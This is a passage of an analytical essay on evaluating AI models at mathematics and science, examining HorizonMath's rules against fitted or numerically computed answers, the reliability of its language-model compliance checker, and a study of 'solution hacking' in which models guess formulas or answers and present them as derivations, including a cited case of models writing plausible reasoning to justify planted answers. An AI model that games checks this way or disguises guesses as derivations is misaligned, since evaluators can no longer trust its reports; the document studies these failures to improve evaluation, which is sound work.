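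On balance, publication seems right for HorizonMath. But the builders then cannot rely on the undisclosed digits to guard against fitting, because a model may have fitted all twenty digits of the numerical check. Unless the check covers more digits, they have to rely on Rules 6 and 8, which are against stored and fitted digits.

### Twenty digits or a hundred

Checking more digits would take almost no extra work, since submissions already run at 100 digits and the evaluation scripts report digit counts in each run's summary.

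The effect depends on how the submission gets its digits:

| Submission | 20 digits | 100 digits |
|---|---|---|
| Fit with π/104 for W₄ | Fails | Fails |
| Formula fitted to 20 computed digits | Passes | Fails |
| First 24 terms of S₅ | Passes | Fails, but 150 terms would pass |
| Three Halley steps for the 3-core threshold | Passes | Fails, but four steps would pass |
| Pasted decimal with 30 digits | Passes | Fails, but a longer one would pass |
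| Quadrature at the working precision | Passes | Passes |
| Restatement, such as ½F for S₅ | Passes | Passes |

The gain is largest in the second row. By the counting argument, a relation among the target and three constants needs coefficients of about seven digits to match twenty digits by accident, and about 34 digits to match a hundred. No checker would overlook 34-digit coefficients. A longer match also protects correct answers. The formula for the challenge sum C needs about 46 matching digits, so a sceptical checker would have no reason to accept it after a 20-digit check.

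Against the other shortcuts, checking more digits mostly catches answers written for a shorter check. Tanh-sinh quadrature can go from 20 digits to 100 by doubling its number of points only three more times, and `quad` makes these adjustments automatically.

Builders could go further by keeping the number of digits secret until they run the submission. The function would take the required precision as an input, and they might ask for 300 digits in one run and 700 in another. A pasted decimal or a fixed truncation would eventually fail, but a truncation that adds terms as the requested precision rises would still pass, and it is easy to write. For S₅, summing two terms for every digit requested is always enough.

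Checking a hundred digits instead of twenty would probably bring only a modest practical gain, judging by the seven rejected submissions that Wang and colleagues print. Three of them, the two fits and the three-point quadrature formula, already fail at twenty digits. The other four contain an `nsum` call or loops that refine an approximation, and would probably reach a hundred digits with little or no change.

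Still, requiring more digits removes the shortcuts that are hardest to recognise from their code, such as a short fit or a three-point rule, which can look like an ordinary formula. Quadrature that adapts to the precision survives, but it is easier to spot because it needs a library call or a loop.

Requiring all 100 digits would be a mistake, because rounding can make the last few digits wrong even when the formula is correct. If a formula subtracts two numbers that agree in their first five digits, a calculation at 100 digits leaves about 95 correct digits. Wang and colleagues set their scripts to 110 digits, presumably for this reason. Checking 80 or 90 digits would allow for such losses and still require far more digits than a short fit could match.

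### Targets with few known digits

Some reference values are too short for that. In the April 2026 data file, the critical mass of the Townes soliton, a self-trapped beam of light, is given to 25 digits, the hard-square entropy constant to 44, the Ramanujan–Soldner constant to 45 and Bernstein's constant to 50. All four are long enough to check more than twenty digits. The Ramanujan–Soldner value is short only because nobody extended it. One call to a root-finder on li(x) = 0 gives as many digits as the builders want.

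Six other constants have fewer than twenty digits, and their last digits are not always reliable. The following table counts the digits that stay the same across the published error range, where the sources give one, and subtracts the five that a prompt may show.

| Target | Reference value | Reliable figures | Left to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-avoiding walks, triangular grid | 4.15079722 | 8 | 3 |
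| Self-avoiding walks, cubic grid | 4.684039931 | 8 | 3 |
| Monomer–dimer constant | 0.662798972834 | 8 | 3 |
| Self-avoiding walks, square grid | 2.63815853032790 | 13 | 8 |
| Tracy–Widom variance | 0.8131947928329 | 13 | 8 |
| Site percolation threshold, square grid | 0.59274605079210 | 14 | 9 |

For the first three, about one in a thousand formulas fitted to the displayed digits would pass a check of the remaining digits alone. Checking every listed digit would not solve this, because a correct formula could then fail on a digit that is only an estimate. For example, the monomer–dimer constant comes from counting the ways to place dominoes on a grid with gaps allowed, and the best bounds on it, 0.66279897190 and 0.66279897284, agree to only eight decimal places.

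More computation could probably give more digits of the Tracy–Widom variance, which describes fluctuations in the largest eigenvalue of a random matrix, since the data file lists the mean of the same distribution to more than sixty figures. Twenty reliable figures would be hard to obtain for self-avoiding walks, because their digits come from very large counting projects or simulations. A formula for one of these constants would need support from a derivation, since a numerical match can hardly count as evidence.

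### Formulas tested at undisclosed points

A constant has only one value to compare, but a function has as many as the builders care to test. Five of the 59 closed-form problems in the March version of HorizonMath ask for a function. One is the problem of the angular prolate spheroidal eigenvalues, the numbers λ for which

$$-\frac{d}{dx}\Bigl((1-x^2)\frac{dy}{dx}\Bigr)+c^2x^2\,y=\lambda\,y$$

has a solution that stays bounded between x = −1 and x = 1. For each c they form an increasing list λ₀(c), λ₁(c), λ₂(c) and so on, and at c = 0 they are simply n(n + 1). The submitted function takes n and c as inputs. If the model does not know which values the builders will try, it cannot store the answers or fit a formula to them.

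*Good Benchmarks* (2026) gives the general advice to test on examples beyond the one the agent received. The choice of points matters, though, because an approximation may be excellent in one region and useless in another. Treating c²x² as a small correction to the equation gives λ₀(c) ≈ c²/3 − 2c⁴/135:

| c | λ₀(c) | Approximation | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0000333332 | 0.0000333332 | 5 × 10⁻¹⁶ |
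| 1 | 0.319000 | 0.318519 | 5 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 10 | 9.228 | −114.8 | 124 |

This would look almost exact if tested only near c = 0, so the test points should include large values of c and several values of n. Even then they cannot cover every case, and the rubric separately requires the compliance checker to confirm that a formula applies to the whole range in the question.

The test-point column in the HorizonMath data file is blank for every problem. For another function problem, the energy levels of a quartic oscillator, the source note cites a published table of 40-digit eigenvalues. If builders took their test points from such a table, a model could guess the points.

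*Accelerate Bench* (2026), in which AI agents try to make scientific programs run faster, avoids this by generating new inputs. An agent can test its program on a few public inputs, typically two, and a hidden verifier then scores it on about four others, which are often larger or freshly randomised for each evaluation. HorizonMath could do something similar for λₙ(c) without hiding any code, though not for a single constant, which has no inputs to vary. The builders would publish a script that computes λₙ(c) for any n and c, draw the points at random after the model has answered, and publish those too. Outsiders could then repeat the whole test, and no model could have prepared for the particular values.

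A submission can still compute the eigenvalue when the builders run it. The usual truncated matrix, written in terms of Legendre polynomials, can be very small. For λ₀(1), two rows give an error of 7 × 10⁻⁶, three give 6 × 10⁻¹⁰, and six give 3 × 10⁻²⁵, which is enough to pass a 20-digit check. Larger values of n and c need more rows, but the code can add them automatically. Mathematica's *SpheroidalEigenvalue* function evaluates these numbers to arbitrary precision for any inputs.

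A time limit can rule out slow run-time computation. *Exploring Structures in Physics Problems* (2026) tests whether AI agents can find efficient ways to calculate partition functions, which are sums over all the states of a physical system. Its verifier runs the submitted function on a list of inputs, allows 30 seconds for the set, and compares each result with a brute-force calculation to a relative accuracy of 10⁻⁶. A brute-force submission would run out of time on a large enough system. A limit short enough to exclude computing the spheroidal eigenvalues from a six-row matrix would also exclude most special functions.

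Builders could also turn some of the constant problems into function problems. Rogers's hypergeometric formula covers the Mahler measure of x³ + y³ + 1 − kxy for general k, but HorizonMath asks only about k = 5. Asking for the whole family and testing several values of k would make a numerical coincidence much less likely. The same change would not suit the Airy moments, because requiring a formula for every moment would mean rejecting a correct formula for the fifth alone.

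## Checking submissions against the rules

Benchmark builders can state the admissibility rules in the prompt and rely on the model being tested to comply. They can also run a program that searches the code for forbidden calls, or have a language model check the submission. HorizonMath states the rules in the prompt and has a language model, the compliance checker, check each submission.

### Asking, scanning and reading

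Instructions take almost no effort to write and can cover every shortcut, including those that no program could detect. Some models take them into account. DeepSeek V4 Pro's reasoning, for example, included the statement that its formula for the fourth Airy moment was "entirely within the allowed set". But instructions provide no check on submissions, and models given Wang and colleagues' rules still submitted integration loops and fitted coefficients.

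The prompts may even encourage models to fit a formula to the digits. According to the prompt for the fifth Airy moment, the model "must propose an accurate candidate solution" even if it cannot prove it. A model that has found no formula therefore cannot decline to answer, and it has five digits to fit one to.

A scanning program works on the structure of the code. Python can turn any submission into a tree of its operations, from which the scanner lists every function call and compares the names with a list of forbidden ones. The scan takes milliseconds, gives the same result every time, and anyone can repeat it. Its reach is limited, as a comparison with the rubric's eight rules makes clear:

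| Rule | What a scan for forbidden names can find |
|---|---|
| 1. Numerical integration | Calls such as `quad`, but not a hand-written routine |
| 2. Finite truncations of infinite series | Nothing, since exact finite sums use the same loops |
| 3. Numerical root-finding | Calls such as `findroot`, but not Newton's method written out |
| 4. Restating the defining expression | Nothing, since `hyper` is a permitted function |
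| 5. Unevaluated infinite series, products and limits | `nsum` and `nprod`, including harmless finite uses |
| 6. Hard-coded or encoded target values | Nothing, since the digits are in numbers and not in names |
| 7. Circular identities | Nothing, since `gammainc` is acceptable for other targets |
| 8. Numerical parameter fitting | Nothing |

Wang and colleagues print a line or two from each of seven rejected submissions, and only the boson series excerpt contains a forbidden name. The fit for W₄ calls `hyper` and `pi`, which the rules allow. The three-point formula for the seven-dimensional box integral calls only `sqrt`, and Halley's method uses only arithmetic. A hand-written quadrature routine also contains no forbidden name, because it integrates through the way its loop spaces the points and adds up the results.

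A stricter scan would catch more of these, but it would also reject good answers. Banning loops would block the home-made quadrature, but also the exact finite sum for a Bessel function. A limit on the size of numbers could block the denominator 1813961, but to block π/104 as well, it would have to be 103 or lower, which would also reject the proven formula for the challenge sum C, because it contains 11/720. A scan of the code alone cannot catch restatements, since the same hypergeometric value can be a restatement of one question and a real answer to another.

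A language model used as a checker can in principle catch all of these shortcuts. It can recognise tanh-sinh quadrature without seeing the name, and it can compare the answer with the problem's definition. However, its verdicts may change from one run to the next, and they depend on its mathematical knowledge. The checker also reads text written by the model under test, so it might accept an odd coefficient because a comment in the code credits it to a published theorem, whether or not the theorem exists. Removing comments first would prevent that but would also remove genuine derivations, which are often the best evidence that an odd-looking formula is legitimate.

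A scan would still be useful alongside the checker, because it would catch a `quad` call deep inside a long helper function that a language model may miss. The builders could manually review any submission on which the two disagree.

### How the compliance checker reaches a verdict

HorizonMath's checker is Gemini 3.1 Flash, one of Google's faster and cheaper models. The checker's rubric opens with two principles that apply before any of the numbered rules.

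Task fulfilment requires the answer to be the kind of object the problem asks for, in the form it asks for, and to cover the whole range of inputs. For example, one problem is titled "Structural Identification of the Calabi-Yau Variety for C₅". A Calabi–Yau variety is a kind of geometric space, but the reference for this problem in Wang and colleagues' data file is a single number, 9586.94…. A formula could return that number without identifying any space, and it would pass the numerical check. Only the checker can reject it for not answering the question.

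The other principle is to judge the mathematical expression and not the library's internals.

After the rules, the rubric sets out a procedure:

1. Identify the original definition of the target and every restriction specific to the problem.
2. Check that the response answers the question and, for a function, covers all the inputs.
3. Apply the eight rules to the mathematical expression.
4. Look for encoded digits, fitted parameters and circular identities.
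5. When rejecting, name the failure to answer the task or the most specific rule broken, and cite a concrete feature of the code. When accepting a borderline answer, explain why it is not one of the forbidden kinds.

Requiring the checker to cite a concrete feature makes a rejection easy to review. If it cites an `nsum` call, a reader can find the call and see that rule 5 applies. The requirement helps less when the rejection is for fitting. The checker correctly cited π/104 as an arbitrary correction in the W₄ submission, but it could cite 17/32 or 11/720 in the formula for C just as precisely and be wrong. Someone still has to decide whether the cited feature justifies the rejection.

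The number of matching digits would settle many of these cases, but the rubric treats numerical accuracy separately, and the checker judges whether a submission was fitted to the digits by how it looks. The benchmark's builders could run the full numerical comparison first and give the checker the digit count.

Some of the remaining decisions, such as telling a truncated matrix from an exact one, are hard even for a mathematician. Wang and colleagues leave them to a fast, cheap model, which has to judge answers written by stronger models.

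### Matching answers that broke the rules

Wang and colleagues count, for each model configuration, the submissions that passed an initial comparison of digits but that the checker then rejected. The best configuration scored 13 of the 113 problems, so the number of rejections gives a minimum for the share of matching closed forms that broke the rules. For example, if a configuration had 50 rejections and at most 13 accepted answers, at least 50/63 (about 79%) of its matching submissions broke the rules.

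| Configuration | Rejected after matching | Minimum share of matching closed forms |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | 50 | 79% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 43 | 77% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol Max | 16 | 55% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 13 | 50% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 10 | 43% |

The true shares are probably higher, since most models solved fewer than 13 problems and some of their solutions were constructions, not closed forms.

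Assuming GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex answered each problem once, a benchmark that used only this first comparison would have credited it with solving at least 44% of the problems. The best score under the full rules is 11.5%, so most of the answers such a benchmark counted as mathematical discoveries would have come from numerical computation and curve fitting.

The same model had 50 rejections in one configuration and 16 in another, so the setup seems to matter a great deal. In Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, a model can write and run programs before it answers, so it can easily compute a target to high precision. A model that has the digits but no formula may then submit the program as its answer.

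A low violation count may reflect wrong answers rather than compliance, because a submission is counted only if its digits match. DeepSeek V4 Pro's wrong guess at a knot volume, for instance, would not have counted. The counts are therefore likely to rise as models get better at computing, unless the models also follow the instructions more often.

Scores have gone up since the first release. In March 2026, Wang and colleagues reported that GPT-5.4 Pro solved 7% of 101 problems, and that Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each solved 3%. The seven problems GPT-5.4 Pro solved were five calibration problems and two constructions. Connection errors left 13 problems without a result for that model.

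There is little evidence outside the paper. AnotherWrapper (2026), a website that indexes AI models, listed Tencent's Hy3 in first place on 20 August 2026 with 7.1%, or 8 of 113 problems, followed by Seed 2.1 Turbo. The ranking is incomplete, because the paper reports a higher score of 11.5%. AnotherWrapper attributes its scores only to "public evals", so it is unclear whether anyone ran the compliance checker on Hy3's answers. This uncertainty matters for any score from outside the project, because in the March instructions for the released code, Wang and colleagues describe the digit comparison for closed-form problems but do not mention the checker.

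### How close the rejected answers were

The meaning of these counts depends on how many digits the first comparison required. Wang and colleagues already asked for 20 matching decimals on the March project page, but the printed rejections cannot all have met that standard, because the fit for W₄ matches only seven decimals and the fit for the six-dimensional box integral matches only twelve.

The seven-dimensional box integral, which is also an average distance, is a stranger case. Each coordinate contributes 1/3 to the average squared distance, which is therefore 7/3. An average distance can never exceed the square root of the average squared distance, so

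$$B_7(1)\le\sqrt{7/3}\approx1.5275 .$$

The reference value in the April 2026 data file from Wang and colleagues is 2.10316…, which cannot be correct, since numerical integration gives about 1.5041. A correct closed form would have been marked wrong against that file, and no compliance checker could have prevented this.

The rejected three-point formula could not have matched the listed value of 2.10316 either. It is probably a Gauss rule that reproduces the average squared distance, and if so, the same upper limit applies to it. The rule gives about 1.5044, which differs from the listed value in the first digit. The formula must have passed the screen against some other reference value, or the screen did not compare digits in the ordinary sense. If the builders had the correct value at the time, agreement to three decimals was enough to pass.

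The most plausible explanation is that there were two comparisons. A loose one would discard answers far from the target, and the rest would go to the checker and then to the 20-digit comparison. This would save calls to the checker and explain why the paper's diagram and its appendix put the checker at different points.

The counts would then mix two kinds of submission. Some, such as a full-precision quadrature, would have scored a point if the checker had not rejected them. Others, such as the π/104 fit, would have failed the 20-digit comparison anyway. GPT-5.6 Sol's 50 rejections in Codex are therefore an upper limit on the points it lost solely because of the checker. The 44% it would have scored under a loose screen would also be lower under a strict one. Three of the seven printed examples would have failed the comparison anyway, but Wang and colleagues chose the seven as illustrations,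 so that proportion cannot be applied to the other rejections.

The builders could show how many of the rejected submissions would have passed without the checker. Their scripts already count matching digits, so they could tabulate the counts for those submissions without running any model again.

### Evidence on the checker's reliability

Wang and colleagues call their approach "extremely robust", but almost all their evidence is about whether the checker accepts answers that break the rules, rather than whether it rejects answers that obey them.

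According to the appendix, no bad answer can have been accepted, because only one submission, GPT-5.4 Pro's formula for I₀, had ever passed both the numerical check and the checker, and a human expert in applied mathematics had double-checked it. This reasoning is sound for a benchmark that accepts very few answers, since somebody can inspect all of them and would soon find a wrong acceptance.

The appendix is out of date. The main text reports four accepted closed forms on unsolved problems, so the appendix's argument now needs three more confirmed formulas. It also leaves out the calibration set. All ten Level 0 problems in the April data file ask for a closed form, and in March the three models produced eleven solutions to them, counting each model's solutions separately. Those eleven answers had presumably passed both checks too.

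Even a small error rate would matter, because violations far outnumber solutions. If a model submits 50 inadmissible answers that match to 20 digits and the checker misses 2% of them, the model gains one undeserved point on average. At 5% it gains two and a half, a sizeable addition to a score of 13. The five counts in the table add up to 132 rejections. If all 132 were correct and the checker missed no violations, the rule of three would put its miss rate below about 3/132, or 2.3%, with 95% confidence. That would be a good result, although the rule assumes independent cases and these come from the same set of problems.

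Wang and colleagues also write that the checker correctly flagged every unacceptable solution. Confirming this requires a list of unacceptable solutions compiled without the checker's help. Expert review of the accepted answers provides part of this list, since any violation the checker missed would be among those answers, but it does not show whether the checker wrongly rejected acceptable solutions.

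Wang and colleagues do not report how often the checker rejects good formulas. The accepted answers cannot supply that rate, because any good formula the checker threw out would be among the rejected ones. Some indirect evidence suggests that the checker does not apply its rules too literally. GLM 5.1 received credit for ζ(3,3,3) despite rule 7's clause on standard identities, and the accepted formula for I₀ had no proof when the model submitted it. These cases show that the checker can accept a good answer, but they do not show how often it fails to.

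A proper test would take little work. The builders could paste their own scripts for computing reference values into the answer template, which would produce submissions that certainly break the rules. The March collection had 59 closed-form problems, so this would give several dozen labelled violations. These would be easy to detect because they call `quad` or `findroot` by name, so the builders would also have to add some home-made integration loops, short fits and restatements.

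Known formulas can serve as the admissible cases. The calibration set supplies perhaps eight. Of the other two problems, one asks for the resultant of T₃₀ and P₂₀, which has no known general formula, and the other asks for the Stieltjes constant γ₁, a coefficient in the expansion of the zeta function near its pole. The source note for γ₁ cites its decimal expansion rather than a formula, and rule 7 excludes answers like the mpmath function that returns γ₁ directly. Eight cases are far too few, but the literature contains thousands of integrals and sums with proven closed forms. The builders could test the checker on a few hundred of these, including some with ugly coefficients, and count how many it rejects. If it rejected none of 150 admissible formulas, the same rule of thumb would put the rate of wrong rejections below 2%.

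The builders could also run the checker ten times on every stored answer and publish the disagreements. An answer that passes six times out of ten needs human review, though consistent verdicts can still be wrong.

### What experts have confirmed

The paper presents six new results, four of which are closed forms. Three results came from GPT-5.4 Pro and three from GPT-5.6 Sol. The formula for I₀ has the strongest support, since Bohle has proved it and Wang and colleagues have their own derivation.

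The other two are constructions, so the compliance checker matters much less because a program can verify the object itself. One concerns the Kakeya problem of finding how small an area can contain a line segment in every direction. In the benchmark's version, 128 thin triangles with fixed slopes can slide up and down, and the aim is to maximize their overlap. GPT-5.4 Pro's arrangement covers an area of about 0.10915, and Wang and colleagues confirmed their initial result with exact rational arithmetic.

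The construction nevertheless shows why an expert should look at accepted answers. Wang and colleagues first reported an improvement of 8.44% over an arrangement by Keich. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve system had already found a better arrangement than Keich's, with an area of 0.11481, and the improvement over that is 4.93%. The area was correct in both comparisons, but the program could not detect that the published record it was using was out of date.

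The remaining result lowers a constant in an upper bound on Ramsey numbers, which measure how large a network must be before a certain pattern becomes unavoidable. The bound has the form c^k, and the submitted functions reduce c from about 3.7992 to 3.6961. The validator checks the conditions of a published theorem with interval arithmetic, which tracks rounding errors. This method loses too much accuracy for inputs below 0.001, so the validator replaces the submitted functions there with formulas from the earlier paper. A specialist has to confirm that the replacement is legitimate, because rerunning the program would only make the same replacement again.

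Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the compliance checker may accept answers that exploit subtle loopholes and reject valid ones built in unusual ways. They think automatic checks reduce the time experts spend on verification but do not remove the need for it. The evidence supports this more modest claim better than it supports "extremely robust".

The checker saves experts time because they read only the submissions it accepts. If it rejected a valid formula, no expert would read it. For a benchmark meant to find new mathematics, this is a worse mistake than accepting an invalid formula, because only four closed forms have been accepted so far and losing even one discovery would matter. Reading all 132 rejected submissions at five minutes each would take about eleven hours. The experts could shorten that by starting with the ones that match at least 80 digits and contain no loop or forbidden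 call.

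## Judging how an answer was reached

A compliance checker can find a quadrature loop in a submission, but a clean formula does not show how the model found it. HorizonMath accepts a true formula even if the model found it by trial and error, because its builders want the formula. Most science and mathematics benchmarks use problems with known answers to test whether a model can do the reasoning, so it matters how the model reached its answer. Usually the only evidence of that is the solution it writes out.

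### What makes a method a shortcut

To decide whether a correct solution counts as solution hacking, Ren and colleagues ask whether experts would accept its method as a way of exercising the ability the problem targets. The method may differ from the reference solution. They apply three tests:

- **Targeted step.** The shortcut replaces a step that the problem is meant to test. Guessing an incidental value along the way is not enough.
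- **Bypass.** The strategy replaces the targeted ability, and is not just another legitimate way of using it.
- **Support.** The reasoning does not establish the answer independently. It shows only that a candidate fits some of the conditions.

On this view, whether a technique is a shortcut depends on its role in the solution. Two chemistry solutions from their study illustrate this. Both models had to identify a metal salt and did so by testing candidate compounds. One model first derived an equation from the data relating the mass of the rest of the compound to the mass of the metal. It then tried iron, checked every condition and used the same equation to exclude the rivals. The other model recalled thallium sulphate and checked that it is 81% metal by mass, as the question required. It never computed the figures for thallium carbonate (87%) or thallium nitrate (77%), so nothing in its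 solution ruled them out. Ren and colleagues count only the second solution as hacked.

They sort hacked solutions into five strategies and a residual group. The shares below are percentages of the hacked solutions in each subject.

| Strategy | What the model does | Maths | Physics | Chemistry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numerical search | Closes in on a value by repeated evaluation | 9.1 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
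| Enumeration | Tries candidates, often stopping at the first that fits | 7.2 | 0.7 | 4.3 |
| Pattern guessing | Extends a few cases to a general rule | 8.4 | 2.2 | 0.7 |
| Formula guessing | Assumes a formula and checks or fits its constants | 44.0 | 65.5 | 18.8 |
| Answer guessing | Proposes an answer and checks that it is consistent | 24.7 | 11.5 | 60.1 |
| Other | For example, drops a condition and solves an easier problem | 6.7 | 18.7 | 14.5 |

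The shares are rough estimates, because an early version of the judge and the human experts agreed on the strategy in only 48% of the solutions that both had flagged.

Pattern guessing is close to digit fitting. One model had to find a formula for a sequence beginning 1, 3, 4, 6, 8, 9. It guessed that the nth term was n times some fixed number, rounded down, and used the tenth term, 16, to estimate that number as about 1.6. It then chose the golden ratio, 1.618…, but any number from 1.6 up to 5/3 would have fitted those seven terms.

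The emphasis on roles also explains how two benchmarks can treat the same search differently. If an exam question asks for a known integral, a model that finds the value with PSLQ skips the integration the question tests. For an unsolved constant, experts accept a PSLQ search as a normal way to look for a formula. The search would still fail the support test, since even 140 matching digits are not a derivation, but HorizonMath allows it because the benchmark treats the result as a conjecture.

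### Six consecutive primes

Ren and colleagues' main mathematical example is less convincing. The task is to find the six consecutive primes whose product is a given 32-digit number N. The model took the sixth root of N, about 200162.3, and concluded that the primes must lie near it. It then tested the odd numbers from 200130 to 200200 for primality and multiplied runs of six primes until one gave N. Ren and colleagues classify this as a numerical search that replaces the intended number-theoretic derivation, and say it meets all three of their criteria.

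The support test is the easiest to check. The smallest of the six primes must be below the sixth root and the largest above it, so only five runs of consecutive primes are possible. The rounded root fits one of them:

$$200131,\quad 200153,\quad 200159,\quad 200171,\quad 200177,\quad 200183 .$$

The average of the six primes is 200162.33. Every whole number has only one factorisation into primes, so showing that these six multiply to exactly N proves the answer, however the model found them. In the thallium case, by contrast, other compounds remained possible.

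The other two tests depend on what the problem was for. Ren and colleagues do not say which derivation it was meant to elicit, and it is hard to think of one that avoids estimating the size of the primes and testing numbers nearby. Their list of legitimate uses includes testing candidates where that is an accepted method and the check is conclusive, so the solution seems legitimate by their standard. It could still be a shortcut if the problem came from a contest without computers and relied on a trick for narrowing the search by hand, but they do not mention such a trick when they describe the problem.

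The example is consistent with the idea that a technique's role decides the matter, but it shows that somebody has to judge what a problem was meant to test, and reasonable people may disagree. Ren and colleagues had one expert label each solution, and the experts later reviewed their own labels, so the data can't show how often two experts would agree.

### How often models take shortcuts

The main part of the study covers 3,528 solutions by eleven models to contest and research-level problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry. The models were prompted to reason step by step, with no mention of shortcuts. Experts with doctorates in the relevant fields labelled 300 solutions to calibrate an automatic judge. They did not know what an earlier automatic audit had concluded. Ren and colleagues used 180 of the labelled solutions to refine the judge's instructions and kept the other 120 for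 a final test.

A panel of three models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.2, judges each solution by majority vote. The models are given the problem and the solution but not the reference answer. No model judges its own work, so a solution by one of the three is flagged only if the other two both vote to flag it.

Shortcuts were rare on easy problems and common on hard ones:

| Problems | Models in the main comparison | Newest version in each model family |
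|---|---|---|
| Textbook | 2.2% | 2.2% |
| Contest | 28.3% | 16.1% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 37.4% | 26.3% |

The middle column exaggerates the rise somewhat, because only strong models attempted the textbook problems, while all eleven attempted the others. The last column gives a fairer comparison, and the rate still rises steeply. Factors other than difficulty also affect the rate. Models took shortcuts in 16% of solutions on PHYBench, a hard physics benchmark, and in 42% on the mathematics questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very difficult questions written by experts. Ren and colleagues suggest that whole numbers and names are easier to search for than formulas.

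A shortcut inflates a score only if it produces the right answer. Depending on the model, between 8.2% and 44.1% of credited answers came from hacked solutions. GPT-4.1, an April 2025 model that Ren and colleagues deliberately included as a weak reference, had the highest share. The figure was 21.0% for GPT-5.5 and 23.7% for Claude Opus 4.8. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the lowest share, but it was also a member of the panel and benefited from the two-vote rule.

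Removing hacked answers changes the ranking. GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy, 48.1%, but its derivation-adjusted accuracy, the share of problems answered correctly without solution hacking, was 38.0%. Kimi-K3 had an accuracy of 46.9% and the highest derivation-adjusted accuracy, 41.7%.

Weak models took shortcuts more often when stuck, but strong models' shortcuts led to correct answers more often. Only 7% of GPT-4.1's hacked solutions were correct. For Claude Opus 4.7, the published rates imply that about 43% of hacked solutions were correct, compared with 42% of clean ones.

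A number counted as correct if it was within 5% of the reference. The grading instructions, for example, treat 981 and 979 as the same answer. An approximate answer from a rough numerical search could therefore earn credit, and so could a miscounted total. HorizonMath's 20-digit comparison would reject both kinds of answer.

### Whether the rates are lower bounds

The panel agreed with the experts on 75.4% of the labelled solutions. It wrongly flagged 32 of 190 clean solutions (17%) and missed 40 of 103 hacked ones (39%). Because the misses outnumber the false alarms, Ren and colleagues describe all the rates they report as conservative lower bounds.

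That conclusion depends on how common hacking is. The labelled set contained about 35% hacked solutions, partly because Ren and colleagues had selected extra solutions that the earlier audit had flagged. In a set with fewer hacked solutions there are fewer to miss and more clean ones to flag by mistake. If the two error rates stayed the same, the panel would flag the following shares:

| Truly hacked | Flagged by the panel |
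|---|---|
| 10% | 21% |
| 20% | 26% |
| 30% | 30% |
| 40% | 35% |
| 50% | 39% |

The panel would overstate any true rate below about 30% and understate any above it. The 37.4% for Humanity's Last Exam would correspond to a true rate of about 46%, and the 28.3% for contest problems to a true rate of about 26%.

The panel's error rates evidently vary, though. If it flagged 17% of clean solutions in every set, it would have flagged more than 2.2% of the textbook solutions. It must make fewer false alarms on easy problems, and probably on the work of some models as well, so no single correction can turn the published rates into true ones.

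An appendix to the paper has better evidence that the overall rates are too low. It uses an earlier judge and asks what share of the flagged solutions, and of the unflagged ones, the experts considered hacked. In physics the shares were 54% and 17%. The judge had flagged about 13% of the strongest models' physics solutions, so the corrected rate is

$$0.54\times13\%+0.17\times87\%\approx22\%.$$

This calculation allows for the extra flagged solutions in the labelled set. Ren and colleagues report corrected rates of about 37% in mathematics, up from 31%, and 38% in chemistry, up from 21%. Recalculating from the shares they print gives only about 33% for each subject, which is still an increase. Hacking is therefore probably more common on average than the judge's flags indicate. For an individual model with a low rate, such as Gemini's 8.2% of credited answers, the evidence does not support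 calling that rate a "lower bound".

Some of the misses occurred because the judge accepted claims in the solution without checking them. In one case, a model claimed to have checked exhaustively that a number was prime, but the number equals 23² × 1867. Unlike the expert, the judge did not do the arithmetic. Other misses came from chemistry, where the judge would have had to compute the mass fractions of rival compounds.

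A written solution can also hide a shortcut completely. In *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025) trained models on mathematics problems with the answer planted in the prompt. Some models wrote plausible reasoning to justify the planted answer. To detect this, the researchers cut the reasoning short at various points and checked whether the model could already give the answer.

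### Telling models not to take shortcuts

Ren and colleagues also turned the experts' criteria into four prompts for the models solving the problems:

- The *ban-list* prompt names each shortcut and forbids it.
- *Necessity* gives no credit unless the reasoning proves that the answer is the only possible one.
- *Guardrail* explains how the solution will be graded and permits exhaustive enumeration where that is the intended method.
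- *Pre-commit* makes the model name its method before it starts and later mark each key step as derived or guessed.

All four let the model reply that it cannot solve the problem rigorously. Without that option, a model that had found only a shortcut might disguise it as a derivation. The three panel models attempted the same contest and research-level problems with each prompt, producing 1,008 solutions per prompt:

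| Prompt | Hacked solutions | Abstentions | Accuracy | Derivation-adjusted accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 22.3% | 0.0% | 41.5% | 34.7% |
| Guardrail | 12.6% | 13.1% | 39.8% | 35.1% |
| Ban-list | 10.5% | 13.2% | 38.3% | 34.8% |
| Necessity | 9.6% | 16.5% | 37.6% | 34.1% |
| Pre-commit | 6.9% | 22.5% | 33.3% | 31.3% |

Ren and colleagues reason that if the models could have solved the hacked problems properly, forbidding shortcuts should have produced more proper solutions. But derivation-adjusted accuracy hardly rose, and most of the lost score came from models abstaining, so they conclude that much of the original score had depended on shortcuts. The best support for this is that the ban list cut the gap between accuracy and derivation-adjusted accuracy from 6.8 points to 3.5 without reducing the number of clean correct answers.

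The strictest prompt, Pre-commit, lowered accuracy by 8.2 points, of which 3.4 were correct answers that the judge considered clean. Almost all of the loss in clean answers came from Claude Opus 4.7, whose derivation-adjusted accuracy fell from 41.2% to 33.0%. GPT-5.2 lost about one point and Gemini 3.1 Pro less than one.

The loss of clean correct answers was clearest in physics. With the standard prompt, hacked answers accounted for only 1.4 points of the models' 28.1% accuracy, so there was little to remove. Pre-commit nevertheless lowered derivation-adjusted accuracy from 26.7% to 20.9%, a loss of more than a fifth. Even the milder prompts lowered it by about three to four points. One possible reason is that physicists routinely start from accepted formulas and approximations, and a model warned against asserting anything may avoid using them.

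The prompts sometimes helped on easier problems. With the necessity prompt, derivation-adjusted accuracy on contest mathematics rose from 51.9% to 56.2%, so some models apparently could derive answers they had previously guessed. This complicates the argument about ability, because abstaining doesn't prove that a model would have failed. The judge and the prompts also come from the same expert labels, so a model that learned from the prompt to imitate the style of a derivation might pass the judge without reasoning any better.

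The option to abstain would suit HorizonMath because its prompt requires a model to give a candidate even when it has found none. The necessity rule would be unsuitable because it would exclude every formula that the model could not prove.

### Checking the steps for approximations

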